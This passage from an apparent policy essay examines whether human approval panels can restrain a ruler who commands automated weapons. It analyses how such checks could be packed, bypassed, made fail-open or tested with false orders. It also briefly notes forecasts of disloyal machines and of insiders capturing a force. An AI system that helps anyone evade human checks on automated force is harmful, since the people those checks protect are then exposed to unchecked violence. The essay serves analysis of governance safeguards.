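These percentages describe a single request. If the ruler can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint somebody else, the panel may not be able to block him at all. He keeps the approvals already given and needs only enough loyalists to replace the people who refused. He does not have to pack the panel in advance. He can leave independent people in the seats, perhaps for appearances, and keep a few loyalists in reserve.

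A ruler might succeed even without loyalists, by dismissing anyone who refuses. Suppose each replacement is as independent as the person he replaces, and refuses with probability *r*. The ruler then has to ask an average of 1/(1 − *r*) people to get one consent. If *r* is 20 per cent, he fills five seats after asking an average of 6.25 people and dismissing one or two. If *r* is 80 per cent, he has to ask an average of 25 people and dismiss 20.

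Dismissing twenty approvers would take time and be hard to keep secret. While the ruler looked for people who would agree, a crowd outside his palace might grow, or his generals might begin to doubt that he would stay in power. Refusal could still help by causing this delay, but only if most people would refuse the order, because if most would accept it, the ruler might need only an afternoon to replace one or two approvers.

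He could also leave the panel alone and try another centre. If any of the 20 centres can authorise the same machines, he is stopped only if all 20 refuse. With no seats packed, a unanimity rule and *r* at 20 per cent, each centre blocks an order 67 per cent of the time, but the chance that all of them block it is 0.67^20, or less than one in 2,000. Adding centres therefore weakens the check, even though it adds people whose consent seems to matter.

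A state can prevent this by assigning each group of machines to one centre and making it technically impossible for other centres to use them. Besides the shared authorisation and limits on individual command proposed in 2025, Forethought suggests geofencing, which restricts a weapon to a particular area. Judging by the arithmetic, these measures would work better together. Geofencing would stop a ruler from using a packed centre in a distant province to send machines into the capital, and a limit on each person's command would force him to pack more than one centre.

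Adding approvers or centres would do little if the ruler filled all the seats himself. With five approvers instead of one, or 20 centres instead of one, he would still need only a few hundred loyalists. The number of independent people or institutions who choose the approvers is a better guide to how hard it would be to pack the seats with loyalists.

If the ruler appoints one member of each panel and four institutions he does not control appoint one each, he can pack only one seat per panel. With *r* at 20 per cent, the panel would block 59 per cent of his orders if approval had to be unanimous, but only 2.7 per cent if a majority could approve. This protection lasts only if he also cannot dismiss the other four members or go to a different panel. He would then have to win over the institutions themselves, and far fewer than 400 people may run them.

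## Where the comparison between guards and approvers holds and where it fails

Counting loyalists is useful only if approvers would behave roughly as guards have. The five cases and the cross-country studies are about armed men, so applying them to people who approve automated force is always an inference. That inference is safer for some methods of coup-proofing than for others.

### Power to act

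A guard can attack the ruler it protects. Members of Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard tried to in the 1990s, Rifaat al-Assad sent tanks into Damascus in 1984, and the Rapid Support Forces helped to remove Omar al-Bashir. Paine describes two ways soldiers can be disloyal to a dictator, staging a coup and failing to defend him. An approver whose only power is to say no can be disloyal only in the second way.

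The ruler might therefore give an approver's seat to someone he would never trust with a brigade. This conclusion follows from the seat's powers and needs little historical evidence. But it holds only while the seat carries just a veto, and the power to veto could become the power to command in several ways.

If the machines are designed to check only that enough approvals have arrived, and not that the ruler asked for the operation, approvers who agree among themselves can order whatever they like. Five people on a night shift could then control a very large arsenal. An approver who can change a request's area or targets is also partly giving the order.

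A ruler may even create this power on purpose. If he fears that an illness or an air strike could leave him unable to give orders, he will want somebody to have authority to act in his absence, as Hafez al-Assad did when he appointed a committee from his hospital bed. The people he chooses can start operations as soon as they can plausibly say that he is out of reach, and plotters can cut him off themselves, as Bashir's generals did by jamming his telephones.

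Even a pure veto can help a coup that somebody else has started. If a few hundred armed plotters reach the palace and the approvers refuse to release the machines, the plotters have nothing to defeat. A minister who may submit requests could also conspire with a panel willing to approve them, and together they could release the machines, which neither can do alone.

A reader who commented on Heather Roff's essay for Duck of Minerva suggested using cryptographic methods to regulate the commands that automated security forces receive. A system could, for example, require both a request signed with the ruler's key and the consent of the approval panel, which would leave the panel with only a veto. It would also make whoever looks after the key extremely powerful. Nouri al-Maliki's officers often could not tell whether an order from his staff came from him, and checking signatures would leave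 a similar problem, because the signature would be the same whether the ruler or his secretary used the key.

### Why rulers choose mediocre men

Saddam chose a cousin to command the Special Republican Guard partly because the man was not clever enough to threaten him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained such choices in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

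In the model, a ruler hires a right-hand man, the vizier, whose competence is his ability to judge how strong the ruler's enemies are. Those enemies may try to win him over. If he joins a plot that succeeds, they reward him, and if it fails, the ruler kills him. A competent vizier can tell which plots are strong, so he can wait for a strong one and join it. An incompetent vizier can't tell and stays loyal, because the average plot is not worth the risk.

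An invented example shows how this works. Suppose three plots in ten will succeed if the vizier joins, and the rest will fail whatever he does. Loyalty is worth 1 to him, a successful betrayal 2 and a failed one nothing, so he should join only if he puts the chance of success above one half. A vizier who knows nothing about the plotters puts it at 30 per cent and stays loyal every time. If he judges a share *a* of plots correctly, the chance that a plot he thinks is strong really is strong is

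0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*))

For a vizier who is right 90 per cent of the time, this comes to about 79 per cent, and he joins. The chance passes one half when *a* passes 70 per cent, so the ruler in this example is safe only with viziers less accurate than that. An able vizier is more dangerous than a dull one only because he can better tell when betrayal will benefit him, not because he is greedier.

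Promises do not solve the problem, because the ruler can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot, and will give a promised reward only if it still suits him. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to give up competence, although they most need good advice. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two called their model a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates or forecasts.

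Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, tested the trade-off in a laboratory. Players formed small groups, and each group's leader chose a general to fight a war in every round. Everyone in the group gained equally from a victory, so a leader who picked a weak general lost money too. Depending on the group, the general could try to overthrow the leader, the group held elections, or the leader could not lose office. Leaders who faced coups were more likely to pick a loyal general over a more capable one. They were also more likely to rotate their generals, who gained skill from each war, even a lost one, and so became more dangerous the longer they served.

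Coup-proofing was less attractive in the experiment than it might be in real life, because the group went to war in every round and a leader who fell to a coup kept what she had earned from the war. Players still sacrificed ability. Bausch decided who faced the threat of a coup, so the experiment also avoids the main weakness of the cross-country data, in which rulers who fear coups differ from other rulers in many ways. But the players were risking some money, not their lives, and their choices show only that the fear of a coup can lead to this sacrifice, not how often it has done so in real governments.

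The general in the experiment could take the leader's place, which an approver with only a veto cannot do. The approver is closer to the generals whose leaders could not lose office, and those leaders had less reason to avoid able people. Gehlbach is now working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to become the ruler. Such models probably exaggerate the threat to a ruler from an approver who can only veto.

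Egorov and Sonin's reasoning still applies to an approver's power to refuse, since one who is good at judging when the ruler is about to fall will know when to start refusing. His judgment would depend largely on where he gets his information. Bashir's air force chief heard about the crowd in Khartoum from his son, who was in it, and could see his own men leaving their posts. McMahon and Slantchev found that officers can still turn disloyal when they and their rulers hold different beliefs about the threats facing the state. A ruler who controls what appears on the approvers' screens could keep their beliefs close to what he wanted, though their families could tell them otherwise when they went home.

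### Able soldiers and the ruler's survival

*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) argues that regimes at serious risk of a coup are unlikely to organise their armies for the greatest fighting power, because many of the skills that win conventional wars also make an army more dangerous at home. Even a pressing foreign threat may change this only slowly and partially, if at all. McMahon and Slantchev expected strong enemies to make officers more loyal, but war does not seem to have that effect in general. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) reports that coup attempts are about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of all attempts since 1950 happened during a civil war. These findings do not refute McMahon and Slantchev's model, since many rebels are too weak to frighten a general who is thinking of taking power.

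Paine points out that competent officers can expect to keep their careers under the next government, which gives a ruler another reason to doubt them. Less competent soldiers who depend on him can't expect to outlast his rule, so they have more reason to fight. The ruler's odds are the chance that his soldiers will fight multiplied by the chance that they will win if they do. In the invented figures below, the less competent soldiers give him better odds.

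| Who defends the ruler | Chance they act for him | Chance of success if they do | His chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional army | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Personal guard, loyal but less able | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Capable machines with loyal, less able approvers | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The last row is the most important difference between guards and approvers. A guard's loyalty and skill belong to the same person, so a ruler who wants more of one has usually had to accept less of the other. With automated force, the approver supplies the consent and the machine supplies the skill. If this works, the ruler loses very little by choosing approvers who are loyal but mediocre. War on the Rocks, discussing Xi Jinping's purge of the Chinese general Zhang Youxia, notes that leaders have to keep anyone from holding a key post long enough to build a power base. When generals are rotated,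 the army loses some of their experience. A ruler could rotate approvers with almost no such loss, because they would have little experience to begin with.

A ruler cannot always disregard an approver's competence, because it matters whenever the machine is wrong, such as when it has misidentified a target or received a forged order. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes much further and predicts that machines will not be loyal at all, because autonomous technologies will develop in ways that authoritarian rulers cannot predict, align with their values or punish. That forecast is extreme, but if it is even partly right, a ruler will need approvers who can recognise a machine that has gone wrong and stop it. He would then have to look for competence again, and people who can recognise a faulty machine may also notice when his regime is failing.

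With machines, a ruler would therefore probably lose least by using less competent approvers in operations against civilians at home, because a crowd in a square is easy to identify and can't jam a drone. In a war against a capable enemy, with false signals and damaged sensors, a less competent approver could still lose the ruler a battle.

### When people walk away

Armies have often failed their rulers because soldiers abandoned their posts, as happened in Syria in 2024. A ruler with automated weapons could lose nearly all his human supporters and still have all of the weapons, as long as somebody kept them running.

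The designers choose what happens when approvers leave. Some trains have a handle that the driver must keep holding, and they brake if he lets go. If automated force works the same way, an absent approver has the same effect as one who refuses. The system is then easier to stop than any army, since no sizeable army has collapsed because a few dozen men failed to turn up. In a country with 20 command centres and five approvers on duty at each, who must all consent, 20 people could stop everything by staying at home, one from each centre. If a majority is enough, it would take 60, three from each.

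In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expected that when machines replace soldiers, the other side will target leaders, supplies and civilians instead of forces on the battlefield, because a state can replace machines but values its people. He was writing mainly about wars between states. By the same logic, rebels fighting an automated regime would try to bribe, kidnap or kill its approvers. The ruler would then need an armed guard again to protect them, though a much smaller one than before.

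A ruler could use the danger of losing approvers to justify a system that continues without them. It might treat silence as consent after ten minutes, or pass an absent approver's vote to a deputy. It might need consent only to begin, so that machines approved on Monday to enforce a curfew are still enforcing it on Friday, when the approvers have fled. Each arrangement has a legitimate military purpose, which is to keep a country's defences working if a few people are killed or fall ill.

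These arrangements would also make the most common kind of refusal ineffective. Most of the soldiers who abandoned Bashar al-Assad slipped away, or took off their uniforms once their officers had gone, without openly defying anyone. Officials have resisted similarly by working slowly, and Forethought lists both such delay and open refusal among the checks on government that automation may remove. In a system that continues unless stopped, an approver can't protect anyone by leaving or stalling. He has to stay and press the stop button in view of whoever is watching him. The record of guards suggests that far fewer people would do that, although nobody has measured how many.

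When machines replace soldiers, a government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders, and it also loses a reason to limit the harm it does. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that a government that relies on soldiers and police can't do too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or simply let others do so.

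Requiring human approval would preserve some of the discretion that soldiers have, since an approver could still refuse an order. It would do much less to make the government treat the population well. Saddam had to court tribes across the Sunni areas to fill the Republican Guard, while a ruler who needs 400 approvers may have to satisfy only one large village. Losing this pressure on rulers seems more concerning than losing soldiers' discretion, because there are few clear cases of soldiers refusing on principle but many of rulers who had to share money and status with the communities that supplied their troops.

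### What would hold a few approvers

Family ties would probably be about as unreliable at keeping approvers loyal as they are with guards. Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law fled, and Hafez al-Assad's brother tried to replace him. A relative approving force from a screen would be no less ambitious than one commanding guards, though he would have less power to act on his ambition.

A ruler can privilege approvers for much less money than guards. At the reported pay of $22,000 for six months in Yemen, the 10,000 Sudanese fighters sent there would cost $220 million. For less than half of that, a ruler could pay each of 400 approvers $250,000 a year. But a foreign government could also bribe approvers to change sides for less, because there would be far fewer of them. In her essay for Duck of Minerva, Roff pointed out that a leader with autonomous weapons might be able to intimidate his supporters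 instead of rewarding them. He could certainly threaten his approvers, but he would still need armed men or the consent of another panel to carry out the threat.

Shared guilt is harder to judge. An Iraqi secret policeman had often met his victims, and their families knew his face. An approver might never see the people he has helped to kill, and as one of five he can tell himself that the other four would have consented without him. He may therefore find it easier to approve but feel less bound to the ruler afterwards. But the system could record every consent. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of how governments use AI, so that courts and legislatures can check them. The same logs would give a dictator better proof of each approver's crimes than Saddam had against the officials who supposedly served in his firing squads.

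A log would also record refusals. As a ruler weakened, an approver who feared a trial under the next government might want a clear refusal on record. The fear of revenge that had kept him loyal would then give him a reason to refuse. Syria's Alawite soldiers seem to have changed their behaviour in a similar way when the front collapsed, but they could not prove that they had held their fire.

The ruler could watch a few hundred people in a few buildings much more closely than Saddam's five security organisations could watch a corps commander. He could also test approvers by sending them a false order with convincing pictures and dismissing anyone who refused it, whereas no ruler can stage a false massacre to find out whether a brigade would fire. If he did this often, approvers would never know whether an order was real, and some would consent to a real massacre because they believed, or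 could tell themselves, that it was a test. No guard unit in the five cases faced anything similar, and such tests may be the most effective new method that automation offers a ruler. He could not learn from them how the same people would behave once they expected him to lose, because a test can't imitate that situation.

Whether approvers would refuse together depends partly on whether they know one another. A panel of approvers drawn from one family could desert a ruler as suddenly as the Murshidi soldiers left Rifaat al-Assad. The ruler would then have no approvers left, whereas a guard unit that loses one community may keep the rest of its men.

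However, a ruler can separate approvers more easily than soldiers. Troops have to train together, and an army whose commanders may not talk to each other fights badly, as Saddam's did in 2003. Five approvers could work in five cities without learning each other's names, and the machines would operate just as well. Isolation would make a joint refusal harder to organise, but it would also make a lone refusal more likely by removing the pressure to go along with colleagues. A ruler who isolates his approvers would therefore want them to decide by majority rule.

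### A second panel or a second force

Rulers protected themselves from their guards by creating other guards. With automated force, a "second body" could mean very different things, and only some would restrain the ruler.

If a second panel must also consent before the machines can act, it adds people who can refuse. Unlike the Republican Guard or the Saudi National Guard, it can't attack anyone, so it is not a counterweight in their sense. It limits the ruler mainly when he does not control its members. If the second panel can instead overrule the first panel's refusal, it helps the ruler, because he needs only one panel to agree. A constitution could describe either arrangement as independent review.

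A separate automated force that answers only to the ruler would be a true counterweight. He could use it against plotters who had captured the main force, and against that force's approvers if they refused him. He would also have a good technical reason to build it. Insiders or hackers might take over the main force, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, and a second force with different software would be harder to capture in the same attack. But once the second force exists, the main force's approvers can restrain him much less, even if they are completely independent.

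It is less clear that a second, automated force would fight a coup. Erica De Bruin found that guards resist coups mainly because they fear losing their status. Machines have no status to lose, but the people who approve their use of force do, so the explanation applies to them instead. If there are very few approvers, perhaps five compared with thousands of guardsmen, plotters might find it easier to make them an offer than to win over a presidential guard.

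As long as the army consists of humans, creating a counterweight also carries the risk of retaliation that *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* describes. Officers who see machines arriving to replace them have a reason to act against the ruler before the machines are ready. If he gets through that period, and the approvers of the main force really have only a veto, there may be nobody left who could retaliate when he adds another force, so he would be in the most danger during the change from soldiers to machines.

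His death might be dangerous for everyone else. Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war after losing the man who had commanded both. Two automated forces with separate approval panels could also go to war if the panels had the power to start operations. Neither force would shrink through desertion. Gartzke expected wars between machines to be more frequent but less decisive, because neither side can learn from equipment losses how much the other is willing to suffer. If he is right, such a war could last a long time.

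### Loyalists have refused before

The most natural objection is that people chosen for loyalty have many times disobeyed or turned on the rulers who chose them. Bashir's security committee removed him. An Alawite intelligence officer in the Latakia countryside defected because he would not take part in killing Syrians. Several South Korean commanders refused orders in 2024. Approvers would presumably do the same at times.

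Approvers would probably refuse sometimes too. But the men who refused had seen or heard things that a ruler could keep from an approver, and many of them commanded soldiers who were already unwilling. They were also facing an extreme order, which approvers might not often face. According to the comment on Roff's essay, robots do not need to protect themselves as policemen do, so they could use nonlethal force more and give protesters fewer powerful symbols. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became serious. Approvers would then receive many small requests, such as to follow one person, detain another or close a street with tear gas. Someone who would refuse to massacre a crowd might approve all of these requests and so prevent the crowd from gathering.

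Past refusals by loyalists also came late, which limited what they could do for the public. Most, like that of Bashir's generals, hastened the fall of rulers who were already in trouble, and there is little evidence that refusals restrained secure rulers.

### Engineers and maintainers

Even a fully automated force needs people to repair it, supply it and update its software, and those people could stop work. Roff considered a version of this objection and accepted that rulers have always depended on institutions full of people who want something in return. She answered that nobody has yet seen a system of automated oppression, so past dependence may be a poor guide.

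Forethought observes that researchers at AI companies currently have a lot of bargaining power, as their salaries show, and suggests that they could jointly refuse to work on certain uses. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. The example is encouraging, but the scientists were supporting a bill in an elected legislature, which a dictator's engineers could not do.

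Unlike approvers, engineers can seldom stop a particular order, though they can weaken a regime over months. Drones that are already charged and loaded will fly whatever the maintenance crews decide. A strike might ground them in a few weeks, but by then the protest they were sent against would be over. Engineers' influence may also shrink as machines take over more of the repair and programming.

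Software engineers are a greater danger to the ruler than approvers are, because they may be able to do more than refuse. An engineer who can change which orders the machines follow could use them to attack the palace. The work requires skill, so the ruler can't fill these posts with relatives chosen only for loyalty, and he faces Egorov and Sonin's full trade-off between loyalty and competence. Filling the approval posts with loyalists would not protect him from the engineers. He would probably divide their work among rival teams and have them check one another's code, much as earlier rulers had several intelligence services watch the officers and each other.

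### Why not abolish the seats

A ruler strong enough to choose who fills the approval seats may be strong enough to abolish them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that states may come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, and deliberately remove people from some critical processes. Forethought points out that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. On this view, rulers would pack the approval seats only briefly, if at all, before abolishing them.

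A panel packed with loyalists can be useful to a ruler, though some rulers may do better with no human approvers at all. Its members can catch faults and forged orders, and they can take the blame for mistakes. The ruler can also truthfully tell foreign suppliers, allies and his own officials that a human being approved every use of force. He can replace individual approvers as a personnel matter, but abolishing the panel would mean changing a rule in public, which would give his opponents a specific decision and date to object to.

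The five cases contain some evidence that rulers prefer to keep approval bodies they can control. Maliki could bypass the council that had to consent to politically sensitive raids, but he did not abolish it. In 2017, King Salman asked the Allegiance Council to approve his son as crown prince instead of dissolving it.
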